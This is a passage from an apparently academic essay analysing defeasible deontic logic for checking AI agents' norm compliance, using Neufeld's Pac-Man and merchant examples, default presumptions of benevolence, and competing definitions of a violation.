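The first premise claims more than the argument needs, which is only that nobody has a definition they are willing to treat as final. In a world as small as Pac-Man's, a definition is easy. The author could stipulate that Pac-Man is benevolent if and only if he does not eat a person. For the present norms, this gives the same results as a list of one failure plus the default. But Neufeld expects additions to the list. If trapping a ghost in a corner also came to count as not benevolent, the definition would contradict the new norm whenever Pac-Man trapped a ghost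 without eating it. The author would then have to rewrite the definition, but could leave the default as it is.

Neufeld concedes that it may be impossible to describe every non-compliant case, which counts against the second premise. A list can also keep some of the vagueness it was meant to remove. For example, "harming someone counts as not benevolent" is true but hardly easier to apply than "be benevolent". A defender can reply that the premise is only comparative. Criminal codes list offences without describing a good life, and they are useful because the entries are fairly concrete and cover most of the grave and common wrongs. Whether a list of failures is as useful for a machine depends on where the machine works. In the small Pac-Man game, one entry covers the only ghost. A robot in a kitchen with small children would need a far longer list, and there would be less reason to trust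 that list.

One could object to the third premise that an agent in doubt should wait or ask. But waiting is also an action and can do harm. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* forbids Pac-Man to stop where a ghost could move into him, because he would then eat it. If he stood still until he was sure, he could eat a ghost he was trying to avoid eating. Asking is better. Where a person is available and the matter can wait, the third premise is false and the agent need not presume anything yet.

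Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion does not follow. They show only that the checker needs some presumption, which is the first of Ullmann-Margalit's two stages. A presumption of harm would also work: every act would count as harmful until the rules showed otherwise, and the rule author would list safe acts instead of dangerous ones. This would be tedious in Pac-Man's maze, but many workplaces treat strangers near dangerous machinery this way. Justifying a presumption of harmlessness instead requires a further premise about how often each presumption would be wrong and how serious its errors would be.

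### Duties to do something

The conclusion also concerns harmlessness, and many duties require more than avoiding harm. Suppose a household robot has a duty to buy milk (⇒O milkBought), and the program's author follows the pattern of the benevolence norms and adds the presumption ⇒C milkBought. The robot then stays in its charging station all day. The program proves that the robot ought to have bought milk and, since there is no evidence to the contrary, that it did, so the robot passes the compliance check without going to the shop.

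The default works for duties to refrain because a breach of such a duty is an event. Eating a ghost happens at a particular place and time, and it can enter the theory as a fact. Doing nothing normally fulfils the duty, so it is reasonable to presume fulfilment when there is no sign of the event. With a duty to do something, fulfilment is the event. The breach is that the event does not happen, and a theory that contains only facts about what the robot did may contain nothing from which to derive the breach. The sensible default is still that the event did not happen, but here that means presuming a breach, ⇒C ¬milkBought, until a receipt or a carton in the fridge defeats the presumption.

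Neufeld's restriction to continuous duties excludes the shopping trip but does not remove the difficulty, because some continuous duties, such as wearing a helmet while cycling, also require action. Under the presumption ⇒C helmet, a bareheaded cyclist would count as compliant until someone supplied evidence that they were not wearing a helmet.

Benevolence itself may fall on both sides of the line. Neufeld's dissertation opens with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The default suits the first half of that law. Applied to the second half, it would count a care robot as benevolent when it rolled past a resident who had fallen, unless the author had also provided for omissions. One way to do so is a pair of rules:

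- the presumption of inaction: ⇒C ¬help
- the omission rule: fallen, ¬help ⇒C ¬benevolent

If the omission rule has priority over the presumption of benevolence, a robot that finds a fallen resident and moves on is judged not benevolent. A strict rule under which lifting someone counts as helping defeats the presumption of inaction, so a robot that lifts the resident is again judged benevolent. This works, but whoever writes the rules has to foresee each situation in which help is due. In situations nobody foresaw, a robot that does nothing is still presumed benevolent.

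### Permissive and prohibitive closure

A choice between opposite defaults also arises for permissions. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026), in *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, consider an assistant whose users keep revising their instructions. One user, Karli, first says that nobody may share her medical records. After marrying, she allows the assistant to tell her husband which prescriptions she takes, and later she demands that it share her health conditions with her children. The assistant must work out what Karli now believes to be permissible, including in cases she has never mentioned. Her statements are only evidence of this, since she may have no objection to something without having said so.

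Olson and colleagues define two assumptions for those cases. Under *permissive closure*, an action is permissible if the program cannot prove that the user considers it impermissible. Under *prohibitive closure*, an action is impermissible if the program cannot prove that the user considers it permissible. Both use negation as failure, so the program always reaches an answer. They do not recommend either assumption for all purposes. They find prohibitive closure more reasonable for sensitive acts, such as sharing certain information about a user, and permissive closure more reasonable for simple ones, such as walking or sitting.

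The choice has no effect where Karli has spoken clearly. Under either assumption, a later, narrower permission makes an exception to an earlier prohibition, and a later, broader prohibition cancels an earlier permission. If a permission and a prohibition merely overlap, the prohibition applies in the overlap, whichever came first. The two assumptions differ over acts that no statement covers. Suppose Karli's only statement is that the assistant may tell her husband about her prescriptions. Under prohibitive closure, this makes one exception and everything else stays private. Under permissive closure, it changes nothing, because the assistant was already free to tell her husband and may also tell her employer.

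In defeasible deontic logic, an author could write prohibitive closure for one kind of act as a default duty, such as ⇒O ¬share, and treat each consent as a defeater. Permissive closure is the presumed permission in the sports club example. Neither is a presumption about what the agent did. For example, an assistant may be quite sure it is allowed to answer a question and still have no idea whether the answer will do harm.

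Olson and colleagues built a chatbot, SocialBot, that uses prohibitive closure. Before it reveals one user's likes to another, it checks whether it can prove that the first user would consider this permissible, and otherwise replies that it can't say. In one test, a user, Plato, likes juice and soda. He forbids the bot to share his drink preferences with Socrates, then allows it to share his preferences about juice. When Socrates asks what Plato likes, the bot declines to answer because the two norms overlap and the prohibition prevails. The bot replied correctly in all 1,536 dialogues of this kind, which is good evidence that it applies its rules as intended. But the researchers generated the dialogues and set the correct replies themselves, and sharing preferences was the only action they tested, so the result does not show which closure real users would want.

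The method has the same limitation as the milk presumption. It uses norms only to constrain plans that the bot has already chosen, and it treats an obligation as a mere permission. Karli's demand that the bot *must* share her health conditions with her children therefore allows the bot to share them if the occasion arises, but never prompts it to. Neither closure would reveal that the bot had failed in this duty, since both determine only which acts are permissible.

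### What a wrong presumption costs

Sensitivity, the ground on which Olson and colleagues choose between the closures, is partly a matter of cost, and a small calculation can make the comparison explicit. It is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. Suppose that an agent wants to do something that its rules do not classify, and that the chance that the act is harmful is h. If the checker presumes harmlessness and lets the act through, the expected cost is h × H, where H is the cost of the harm. If it presumes harm and blocks the act, the block is needless with probability 1 − h, and the expected cost is (1 − h) × B, where B is the cost of a needless block. Presuming harmlessness is cheaper when

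h < B / (B + H).

With B = 1 and H = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. With H = 200, it falls to 1/201, or about 0.5%. Suppose ten of 1,000 unclassified acts are harmful. With H = 50, allowing all of them results in a loss of 500 and blocking all of them results in a loss of 990, so presuming harmlessness is the better policy. If H rises to 200 while the agent and the frequency of harm stay the same, the loss from allowing them all rises to 2,000, and the checker should block them.

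The same formula shows that the presumption of innocence is a weak analogy for the benevolence default, although the default owes much of its appeal to it. According to a traditional maxim, it is better that a hundred guilty people go free than that one innocent person be convicted. In a trial, the needless block is convicting an innocent person, so B is 100 and H, the harm of freeing a guilty one, is 1. The threshold is then 100/101, and the court should presume innocence until the chance of guilt exceeds about 99%. For most machines, H is larger than B. A robot that is stopped needlessly suffers no injustice, although its users may lose time, and a person it injures may lose much more.

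Whoever writes the norms would make this calculation once for a whole class of acts. A checker that estimated h and H again before every move would be judging each case on its merits and would not need a presumption. Ullmann-Margalit, in an essay published in *Reasoning Practically* (2000), treats a presumption in favour of gathering more knowledge in this way. She writes that defending it means defending the belief that following it will bring better results in the long run than following the opposite presumption or weighing the considerations case by case.

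Different classes of acts can have different defaults, so the same robot might presume that its steps are harmless but its disclosures are harmful. Each common harm that the author adds to the rules leaves fewer harmful acts unclassified, which lowers h and makes the presumption of harmlessness easier to justify.

If the agent can ask someone and get a reliable answer, it should ask whenever the loss from asking is smaller than the expected losses from both letting the act through and blocking it. With a 1% chance of harm and H = 50, the expected loss is 0.5 for letting the act through and 0.99 for blocking it, so the agent should ask if the loss from asking is below 0.5. At H = 200, the expected loss from letting the act through rises to 2, so the agent should ask if the loss from asking is below 0.99.

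The hardest figure to obtain is h, because the author knows least about unclassified acts. Reviewing a random sample of past unclassified acts can help. If the reviewers find no harm in the sample, it must contain about 150 acts for them to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate of harm is below the 2% threshold, and about 600 for the 0.5% threshold. The estimate covers only harms that the reviewers could recognise, and it holds only while the agent works in similar conditions.

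## What counts as a violation

A compliance checker has to turn the logic's conclusions into verdicts. When Pac-Man eats the ghost, a program can prove that he ought to be benevolent and that he was not, which is clearly a violation. In other cases, the program can prove the duty but has either no evidence about whether the agent fulfilled it, or evidence on both sides with no priority between them. The verdict then depends on how the checker defines a violation, and Neufeld's definition changed between 2021 and 2024.

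### Three tests

In Neufeld's dissertation, a violation is O(φ) ∧ ¬φ, meaning that φ ought to be true but is false. In defeasible deontic logic, "false" can mean that a program has proved ¬φ, or only that it has established that φ has no proof. The difference matters because φ and ¬φ can both be marked −∂, meaning that neither is defeasibly provable. A checker can also avoid the question by considering only whether the norms forbid the action itself.

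This gives three tests. Let Th(s) be the theory that contains the norms and the facts about a situation s, and let Th(s, a) be Th(s) plus the fact that the agent performs action a. Let p be any atomic statement or its negation.

- Forbidden-action test: a is non-compliant in s if Th(s) yields +∂O ¬a.
- Missing-proof test: a is non-compliant in s if, for some p, Th(s, a) yields +∂O p and −∂C p.
- Proved-breach test: a is non-compliant in s if, for some p, Th(s, a) yields +∂O p and +∂C ¬p.

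The forbidden-action test comes from the 2021 and 2022 papers on the normative supervisor, a module that turns an agent's situation and norms into a theory and uses a theorem prover to determine which actions comply. Neufeld and colleagues discard every action that the prover shows to be forbidden, and in the benevolence paper Neufeld penalises a learning agent for the same actions. In 2024, Neufeld reconstructed the test from the earlier algorithms, criticised it and replaced it with the missing-proof test. The proved-breach test is the most literal translation of the dissertation's formula into the logic's marks. The test names are descriptive labels that the papers do not use.

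### Passing prohibitions down to actions

The forbidden-action test works only if the prover can get from an abstract prohibition to one on a concrete action, such as moving north.

Neufeld's example is jaywalking. Breaking the law is forbidden (⇒O ¬breakLaw), and jaywalking counts as breaking the law. The constitutive norm naturally translates to jaywalk →C breakLaw. From the fact that somebody jaywalks, this rule derives that they broke the law. It does not yield +∂O ¬jaywalk, because a constitutive rule supports only conclusions about what is the case. The prover would derive no prohibition of jaywalking, so the jaywalker would pass the test.

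The supervisor papers therefore translate such norms as prohibitions that follow from other prohibitions:

O(¬breakLaw) ⇒O ¬jaywalk

If the prover can show that breaking the law is forbidden, it can now conclude that jaywalking is forbidden too. The rule is regulative in form, although it stands for a constitutive norm. On the same pattern, Pac-Man's norms become a chain:

- ⇒O benevolent
- O(benevolent) ⇒O ¬eat(person)
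- O(¬eat(person)) ⇒O ¬eat(blueGhost)
- scared, ghostNorth, O(¬eat(blueGhost)) ⇒O ¬North

"Scared" means that the blue ghost is scared, and "ghostNorth" that Pac-Man could run into it by moving north. When both hold, the prover derives +∂O ¬North from the duty of benevolence through the chain of rules. When the ghost is in the far corner, the last rule does not apply, so moving north is not forbidden and Pac-Man complies. In both cases, the program can check compliance without determining whether the move was benevolent.

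The chain is sound because doing a forbidden thing in any way breaks the prohibition. If Pac-Man must not eat the ghost, he must not do anything that counts as eating it.

However, the translation removes the conclusions that the original constitutive norms would have supported. When Pac-Man moves into the ghost's cell, the program can show why the move was forbidden, but it does not derive that he ate the ghost, so a rule that depends on his having eaten one will not apply. Neufeld and colleagues met this difficulty when they added the norm that if Pac-Man eats a ghost, he must do so while standing still. To work out what would follow from a move north, they temporarily added to the theory an obligation to move north. They also had to add a rule that an obligation to move north implies an obligation to eat the ghost in his path, and give it priority over the prohibition on eating ghosts.

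### Duties that several actions can fulfil

The forbidden-action test can handle an obligation to perform one particular action. The supervisor's theories include rules that let the agent do only one thing at a time, so if Pac-Man must stop, the prover can derive that moving in any direction is forbidden. The test can run into problems when there is more than one way to do what the norm requires.

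Neufeld shows this with the travelling merchant, who in this version of the game must negotiate when bandits attack. Unloading the goods counts as negotiating, because it amounts to a bribe. Neufeld then adds a norm under which singing counts as negotiating too. The merchant may now unload or sing, but may not fight. If the norms pass the obligation down as they passed down the prohibition on breaking the law, they become:

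- O(negotiate), attacked ⇒O unload
- O(negotiate) ⇒O sing

These rules require the merchant to unload and to sing. Since the merchant can do only one thing at a time, an obligation to do either implies a prohibition on the other. The translation has produced a conflict between two actions that were both meant to be acceptable.

The cause is that a prohibition covers every way of doing the forbidden thing, while an obligation does not require every way of doing the required thing. The norms require the merchant to do at least one of the two, but the logic cannot express this because it has no way to assert "p or q".

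Ranking unloading above singing would end the conflict, but singing would then be forbidden even though it fulfils the duty. Dropping the rules about doing one thing at a time would also end the conflict but, as Neufeld points out, only those rules prohibit fighting, so the merchant could then fight without penalty. An author could instead forbid fighting, and every other action that does not count as negotiating, whenever there is a duty to negotiate. This would work for a short list of actions, but the author would have to revise the prohibitions each time another action came to count as negotiating under the norms.

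Neufeld leaves open whether a general translation exists, but concludes that needing such indirect translations is a reason to reconsider the definition of violation. The problem could not have shown up in the vegan version of Pac-Man, because its theory contains only prohibitions.

### Checking for fulfilment

The missing-proof test needs no special translation. The action enters the theory as a fact, and the constitutive norms keep their natural direction:

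- unload, attacked →C negotiate
- sing →C negotiate

When bandits attack, the prover derives +∂O negotiate, which means the merchant has a duty to negotiate. If the merchant unloads, the prover also derives +∂C negotiate from the first of these rules, and if the merchant sings, it does so from the second. Either act fulfills the duty. If the merchant fights, neither rule applies, and the prover returns −∂C negotiate. Fighting is therefore a violation, because the duty is in force and there is no proof that the merchant fulfilled it.

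The test thus allows several ways of fulfilling a duty without listing them in the duty itself. If an author later decides that waving a white flag also counts as negotiating, they need to add only one constitutive rule. The test also handles jaywalking correctly. The jaywalker provably broke the law, so there is no proof that they refrained from breaking it.

Neufeld describes this definition as "more comprehensive and conceptually faithful" than the earlier one, and it is certainly more comprehensive for duties like the merchant's. But everyone who commits a violation in the example did something wrong or failed to do something required, and the definition has a less welcome effect on people who do nothing wrong.

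### Why harmless acts fail

Under the definition of a violation, a pedestrian who waits for the green light and uses the crossing counts as having violated the prohibition on breaking the law. The prohibition is in force, so the prover derives +∂O ¬breakLaw. Compliance also requires the prover to derive +∂C ¬breakLaw. But the only constitutive norm describes a way to break the law, and no rule concludes ¬breakLaw, so the prover returns −∂C ¬breakLaw. Neufeld does not discuss this consequence.

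Pac-Man's case is the same. Without the presumption, no rule has "benevolent" as its conclusion, and the prover returns −∂C benevolent whatever he does. Since the duty is always in force, each move violates it:

| Pac-Man's move | Without ⇒C benevolent | With ⇒C benevolent |
|---|---|---|
| Steps towards a food pellet | violation | no violation |
| Stops in an empty corner | violation | no violation |
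| Eats the scared blue ghost | violation | violation |

Without the default, a checker cannot rank the moves by number of violations, because it reports exactly one for each, and always the same one, "¬benevolent". The default lets the checker distinguish the ghost, for which the prover has derived "¬benevolent", from the food pellet, for which the prover has established only that "benevolent" has no proof.

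Neufeld's own experiments with the missing-proof test did not run into this problem. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and the program directly observes whether a cell is dangerous. When an observable feature is absent, the theory includes its negation as a fact. In a safe cell, the theory therefore includes the fact that the merchant is not in danger, which proves that the merchant has obeyed the prohibition. Prohibitions on single actions also avoid the problem. If the merchant must not fight and moves east instead, the rules about doing one thing at a time prove that the merchant did not fight.

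The problem arises when a duty concerns an institutional concept, such as benevolence or breaking the law, and the constitutive norms state only what counts as an instance of it or only what counts as its absence. The duty to be environmentally friendly in the other merchant game is of this kind, and there the norms do contain a default, ⇒C env.

Institutional concepts are better handled by defaults than by the method used for observable features, which enters their negations as facts whenever nobody has reported them. Applied to institutional concepts, that method would cause opposite errors depending on how the author worded the duty. For benevolence, it would add the fact ¬benevolent to every situation in which nobody had reported benevolence, and even the step towards the food pellet would be a proved breach. For the traffic norm, it would add the fact ¬breakLaw. A jaywalker would then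 provably have broken the law and provably not have broken it, and the missing-proof test would find no violation because the required proof exists. A default avoids both errors, since the author chooses its direction and evidence can defeat it.

### Doubtful evidence

The two clear cases, harmless steps and eaten ghosts, come out right under either of the tests that examine what the agent did, as long as the default is among the rules. Less conclusive evidence separates the tests. Suppose that a robot has the duty ⇒O benevolent and does one of the following:

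- It crosses an empty hall, and there is no evidence against it.
- It punches a visitor, and a strict rule classifies punching as not benevolent (punch →C ¬benevolent).
- It pushes a visitor, and a defeasible rule classifies pushing as not benevolent (push ⇒C ¬benevolent) but has no priority over the presumption.
- It crosses the hall with its bumper sensor switched off, and a defeater makes this a reason for doubt (sensorOff ⇝C ¬benevolent).

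The verdicts in this table come from applying the proof conditions by hand, not from Neufeld's papers:

| Evidence | Missing-proof, no default | Missing-proof, with default | Proved-breach, no default | Proved-breach, with default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (empty hall) | violation | no violation | no violation | no violation |
| Strict (punch) | violation | violation | violation | violation |
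| Defeasible, without priority (push) | violation | violation | violation | no violation |
| Defeater (sensor off) | violation | violation | no violation | no violation |

Under the missing-proof test, the default changes the verdict only for the empty hall, where it supplies the proof of benevolence the robot would otherwise lack. In the other cases something blocks the default, so the robot fails as it would have without the default.

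Under the proved-breach test, the robot in the empty hall passes even without the default, because nothing proves that it was not benevolent. The default is meant to protect harmless conduct, but it changes only the verdict on the push, and for the worse. Without the default, no rule conflicts with the pushing rule, so the program proves that the push was not benevolent and finds a breach. With the default, the two rules are equally strong, so the program proves neither conclusion and finds no breach.

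Giving the pushing rule priority over the presumption makes the push a violation under both tests. Anyone who combines the proved-breach test with a default must set such a priority for every defeasible rule that describes bad conduct. If they forget one, the checker lets that kind of conduct through without reporting anything unusual. Under the missing-proof test, the push still counts as a violation without the priority.

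The forbidden-action test treats these cases differently, because the presumption is a constitutive rule and cannot oppose a prohibition. After translation, the norm about pushing becomes O(benevolent) ⇒O ¬push, and the push is forbidden with or without the presumption of benevolence. The robot with its sensor switched off passes because nothing forbids it to cross the hall. The proved-breach test gives the same verdicts when the default is removed.

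### Where the tests disagree

Neufeld notes that in a consistent theory, every violation under the proved-breach test is also a violation under the missing-proof test, because p is marked −∂ whenever ¬p is proved. The reverse fails when the program can prove neither p nor ¬p. Once contrary evidence has priority over the default, this happens mainly when a defeater applies, as with the switched-off sensor, or when two rules that both rest on evidence tie, as when a push was also a rescue and the author has not ranked the rescue rule against the pushing rule.

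Inconsistent strict rules can reverse the relation between the two tests. If the pushing rule and the rescue rule are both strict, a program can prove both conclusions about a push that saved somebody's life. The proved-breach test then finds a violation because the program has proved the opposite of what was required, while the missing-proof test finds none because the program has also proved what was required.

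The better verdict in a doubtful case depends on its purpose. A checker that screens actions before the agent performs them has reason to count doubt against an action if a harmful act would be much worse than a needless refusal. Blaming an agent or its operator afterwards merely because a sensor was off would be harsher. A program could also apply both tests, since one run of the theorem prover returns the marks for every statement in the theory, and report an act as undecided when the tests disagree.

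The difference also affects duties that depend on a violation. A contrary-to-duty obligation comes into force when the agent has violated another obligation. Suppose the robot has to report any conduct that was not benevolent:

¬benevolent ⇒O report

When the robot pushes a visitor and the pushing rule and the presumption are equally strong, the missing-proof test finds that the robot violated its duty of benevolence. A duty to report the push was supposed to follow from this violation, but the reporting rule applies only if the program can prove ¬benevolent, which it cannot. This mismatch cannot happen under the proved-breach test, because every violation of the duty of benevolence then comes with a proof of ¬benevolent. It also disappears under the missing-proof test if the pushing rule has priority, because the program can then prove ¬benevolent and the duty to report applies.

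For the same reason, an author can write the proved-breach test into the theory as a rule:

O(benevolent), ¬benevolent ⇒C violation

Other rules can then refer to the violation. The logician Alan Ross Anderson proposed a similar approach in 1958, in which "a violation has occurred" is a statement of its own and an act is forbidden if it necessarily leads to a violation. Neufeld mentions Anderson's approach as an alternative that allows explicit reasoning about violations. The missing-proof test does not allow such reasoning, because the mark −∂C cannot be a condition of a rule.

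### Duties to act under each test

The proved-breach test seems better in the empty hall example, because the robot passes even if nobody has written a default, but worse in the merchant example. When the merchant fights instead of negotiating, the program can prove that the merchant neither unloaded nor sang, but not that the merchant failed to negotiate, because no rule has ¬negotiate as its conclusion. The proved-breach test therefore finds no violation in the case that led Neufeld to adopt the missing-proof test.

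A default can repair this too, but it has to make the opposite presumption, that the merchant did not negotiate: ⇒C ¬negotiate. If the merchant fights, the default yields a proof of "¬negotiate", so the fight is a breach. If the merchant unloads, the strict rule gives a definite proof of "negotiate", which defeats the default.

Under the missing-proof test, a duty is presumed unfulfilled until there is proof that it was fulfilled. This suits duties to do something, but duties to refrain need a presumption of fulfilment. Under the proved-breach test, fulfilment is presumed until a breach is proved, which suits duties to refrain but not duties to do something, since those need a presumption of breach.

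An author who does not know which test the checker will use could write both kinds of default, one presuming benevolence and one presuming that no negotiation took place. Each default would be necessary under one test and redundant under the other, where it could still do harm. Under the proved-breach test, the presumption of benevolence can hide a breach, as the push example showed. Under the missing-proof test, a presumption of breach can hide a fulfilled duty. Suppose a household robot has bought milk and the only evidence is a receipt, which defeasibly counts as proof of purchase. If nothing opposes the receipt, the program concludes that the robot bought milk. If the rules also contain ⇒C ¬milkBought and the receipt has no priority over it, the program cannot draw this conclusion, and the robot fails the test even though it bought the milk. The receipt therefore needs priority over the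 default, just as the pushing rule does.

### Permission to eat the ghost

After Neufeld added the explicit permission to eat the blue ghost, Pac-Man went back to eating it. In the logic, this permission is the defeater ⇝O eat(blueGhost).

Under the forbidden-action test, the permission works by breaking the chain of prohibitions. Without it, the prover derives these conclusions when the ghost is scared and just to the north:

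1. +∂O benevolent
2. +∂O ¬eat(person)
3. +∂O ¬eat(blueGhost)
4. +∂O ¬North

With the permission in place, the prover can no longer derive the third conclusion, that Pac-Man must not eat the blue ghost. The defeater blocks this conclusion and no rule has priority over the defeater, so the prover returns −∂O ¬eat(blueGhost). The last rule in the chain then lacks one of its conditions, so moving north is no longer forbidden. Pac-Man must still be benevolent and not eat a person.

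The same permission has no effect under the missing-proof test. The constitutive norms keep their natural direction there, so the prover never derives a prohibition on eating the ghost and the defeater has nothing to block. The prover derives the duty of benevolence, as always, and derives from the eaten ghost that Pac-Man was not benevolent. He has violated the duty by doing something he was explicitly permitted to do. The proved-breach test gives the same verdict, and both verdicts hold whether or not the rules presume benevolence. Neufeld did not rerun this experiment in the 2024 paper, so these verdicts, too, rest on applying the definitions.

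To make the permission effective, an author has to write it as an exception to the duty:

eat(blueGhost) ⇝O ¬benevolent

If Pac-Man eats the blue ghost, this defeater suspends the duty of benevolence, so eating the ghost does not violate it. In all other situations the duty remains in force. But this version fails under the forbidden-action test, because the test uses the theory Th(s), which describes the situation before Pac-Man acts and so does not include the eating of the ghost. The condition of the exception therefore does not hold, the duty stays in force, and the prover works down the chain to forbid the move.

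| Permission in the rules | Forbidden-action | Missing-proof | Proved-breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | violation | violation | violation |
| ⇝O eat(blueGhost) | no violation | violation | violation |
| eat(blueGhost) ⇝O ¬benevolent | violation | no violation | no violation |

Anyone moving a set of norms from the older kind of checker to the newer kind therefore has to rewrite its permissions as well as its constitutive norms. Otherwise, exceptions that used to work will stop working without warning.

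The exception to the duty is also broader than the permission it replaces. Neufeld's larger maze adds an orange ghost, and eating it also counts as eating a person. Suppose both ghosts are scared and in the same cell, and Pac-Man eats them together, though he has permission to eat only the blue one. Under the forbidden-action test with the original permission, the move is non-compliant because eating the orange ghost is still prohibited. Under the missing-proof test with the exception to the duty, there is no violation, because eating the blue ghost suspends the whole duty of benevolence for that move.

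An author can narrow the exception by adding a condition:

eat(blueGhost), ¬eat(orangeGhost) ⇝O ¬benevolent

For this to work when Pac-Man eats only the blue ghost, the program must prove that he did not eat the orange one. That may require another default, ⇒C ¬eat(orangeGhost). Every other kind of conduct that counts as non-benevolent would also need its own condition.

Another option is to remove the norm under which eating a blue ghost counts as eating a person. With the presumption in place, Pac-Man then passes all three tests when he eats the blue ghost, and eating both ghosts is still a violation because of the orange one. However, the program also proves that eating the blue ghost was benevolent, even though the permission only allows Pac-Man to eat it.

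## What counts as evidence, and when it must be available

The verdicts so far have rested on facts that someone already put into the theory. A program that checks a working agent must get its facts from observations, usually before the agent acts, but some evidence about an act may not exist until afterwards.

### From observations to facts

Neufeld's 2024 paper uses a *labelling function* for this step. The program's author lists the properties that a situation can have, and the function L maps each state s to L(s), the set of listed properties that hold in s. In the merchant game the list has 38 entries. One is "attacked", and two concern whether the merchant is carrying wood or ore. The other 35 concern whether each of seven things, such as a tree, a market or danger, is in the merchant's cell or in one of the four cells next to it.

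When the merchant acts, the program enters as facts the action, every property in L(s), and the negation of every listed property not in L(s). Each theory therefore contains 39 facts, one for the action and one for each property on the list. Entering the negations makes what database researchers call a *closed-world assumption*, treating whatever the records do not show to be true as false. This is safe if the records are complete, as they are in the merchant game, where the program can read each cell's contents from the game itself.

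A robot gets its facts only from its detectors. Suppose that "person" is on its list, and its camera fails to detect somebody standing in a dark corridor. The program enters ¬person as a fact, as it would if the corridor were empty, so any rule that restrains the robot near people does not apply. Other evidence cannot correct the mistake. If a microphone picks up footsteps and the theory contains the rule footsteps ⇒C person, the program still cannot conclude that a person is there, whatever the priorities, because a defeasible rule cannot defeat a fact.

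The older version of the supervisor, as Neufeld describes it, enters only the properties in L(s) and leaves the negations out. A better remedy for the robot is to list what the detectors report instead of what is in the corridor. The property "personDetected" is false in the dark corridor, and its negation is a true statement about the camera. The absence of people then becomes a presumption:

- the presumption of absence: ⇒C ¬person
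- the camera rule: personDetected ⇒C person
- the footsteps rule: footsteps ⇒C person
- the failure rule: cameraOff ⇝C person

If the camera and footsteps rules have priority over the presumption that the corridor is empty, either kind of evidence establishes that somebody is there. The failure rule is a defeater, so a switched-off camera blocks the presumption but does not prove that anyone is there.

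Concepts that a default is meant to cover must also stay off the list. No sensor detects benevolence, so if "benevolent" were on the list, the fact ¬benevolent would defeat the presumption at every move, whatever Pac-Man did.

Neufeld does not mention this consequence, and the paper's notation makes the mistake easy. It uses the same symbol, AP, for the properties on the list and for the statements authors use to build rules. Taken literally, this would put institutional concepts such as "negotiate" on the list. But the merchant game's 38 properties do not include "negotiate", so Neufeld evidently intends the list to contain only what the program can observe.

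### Treating a possible harm as a harm

Even complete observations describe only the situation before the move. Whether Pac-Man eats a ghost also depends on where the ghost goes, which he does not know in advance. Neufeld and colleagues therefore use what they call a "cautious" model of action, in which a move that could reasonably lead to eating a ghost counts as eating it.

Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze and a scared ghost is in column 2, row 5. If Pac-Man moves north into row 4, the ghost may step into the same cell. The rules count a ghost as within range of a move if it is in the cell Pac-Man would enter or one step away from it. This ghost is within range, so the prohibition on eating it becomes a prohibition on moving north. This happens even if the ghost will probably go elsewhere. If it chose at random among four open directions, the chance of a meeting would be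 one in four.

A verdict of non-compliance thus means that Pac-Man might eat a ghost, so the number of violations the supervisor reports can differ from the number of ghosts eaten. If Pac-Man is in a corridor with a scared ghost immediately on each side, every available action, including standing still, counts as eating a ghost. The supervisor then reports a violation whatever he does, even if both ghosts turn away and he eats neither. This method is sensible for screening moves in advance, but here it would misreport what Pac-Man did, so a program that also judges past conduct needs separate terms for "might eat" and "ate".

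### The ghost that was not yet scared

The cautious model still allowed one kind of harmful move. Neufeld and colleagues tested a "vegetarian" Pac-Man, who may eat the orange ghost but not the blue one. In 100 games he ate one blue ghost. In the test records, the researchers found a way this could happen even though the supervisor had a compliant action to offer.

Pac-Man and the blue ghost are both about to enter a cell that contains a power pellet, and the ghost is not scared. As Neufeld and colleagues explained in 2022, the supervisor receives only Pac-Man's position, the ghosts' positions, whether each ghost is scared, and the available actions, so it doesn't know where the pellets are. The rule that counts a move as eating a ghost applies only if the ghost is scared, so the prover derives no prohibition and the move passes the check. Pac-Man enters the cell and eats the pellet. The game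 program marks the ghost as scared immediately after Pac-Man's move, before it determines who eats whom, so Pac-Man eats the ghost.

Every fact the supervisor had was true, since the ghost was not scared at the time of the check. But the supervisor lacked the pellet's position and a rule that sharing the pellet's cell with a ghost counts as eating the ghost. More observations would not have supplied the rule. The cautious model did not help because it allows only for the different directions in which a ghost might move, not for a change in the ghost's state.

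The two papers describe the case differently. In 2021, Neufeld and colleagues called it a violation and compared it to an unethical act by an agent that cannot recognise the act as unethical. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues wrote that the move does not, strictly speaking, violate any of Pac-Man's norms, and compared it to a decision whose circumstances change after the agent has committed to it. The earlier description fits better, because Pac-Man was forbidden to eat blue ghosts and ate one. His own move changed the circumstances, and anyone who knew the rules of the game and the position of the pellet could have predicted the result. The later description is right only in the sense that the supervisor could not have derived a prohibition on the move beforehand.

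The researchers then defined certain cells as dangerous and forbade Pac-Man to enter them when a ghost was nearby. The new rules contain the coordinates of those cells, which makes up for the missing observation. With these rules, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts in 100 games, but a fall from one to none is weak evidence that they helped. After more training, he ate none in 1,000 games either with or without the rules. The reason to use the rules is therefore that they directly forbid the dangerous moves, not that they improved the test results.

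### How strong contrary evidence must be

Observations can also conflict, and a checker still has to reach a verdict. Lawyers have long dealt with this problem through the burden of proof. *The Burden of Persuasion in Structured Argumentation* (Calegari, Riveret and Sartor, 2021) points out that the burden of proof matters wherever people discuss a controversial issue to reach a decision.

Prakken and Sartor, in *A logical analysis of burdens of proof*, separate three burdens that lawyers often conflate. The burden of persuasion determines who loses on an issue if the evidence is balanced. The burden of production determines who must offer some evidence to keep the issue open. The tactical burden lies with whoever would lose at the current stage if nobody added anything. According to the summary in *A Formal Model Of Legal Proofs Standard And Burdens* (2010), the burden of persuasion also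 has a standard of proof, the strength of evidence required to meet it.

A compliance check must count a tie for or against the agent, even though it has no opposing parties. The missing-proof test places the burden of persuasion on the agent, who fails if the program can prove neither "benevolent" nor its opposite. The proved-breach test places it on whoever alleges a breach. Under the missing-proof test, the default ⇒C benevolent relieves the agent only of the burden of producing evidence. A robot that crosses an empty hall passes without offering any evidence of kindness, but it fails if equally strong evidence appears against it. Presumptions in United States federal civil cases generally work similarly, shifting the burden of producing evidence but not the burden of persuasion.

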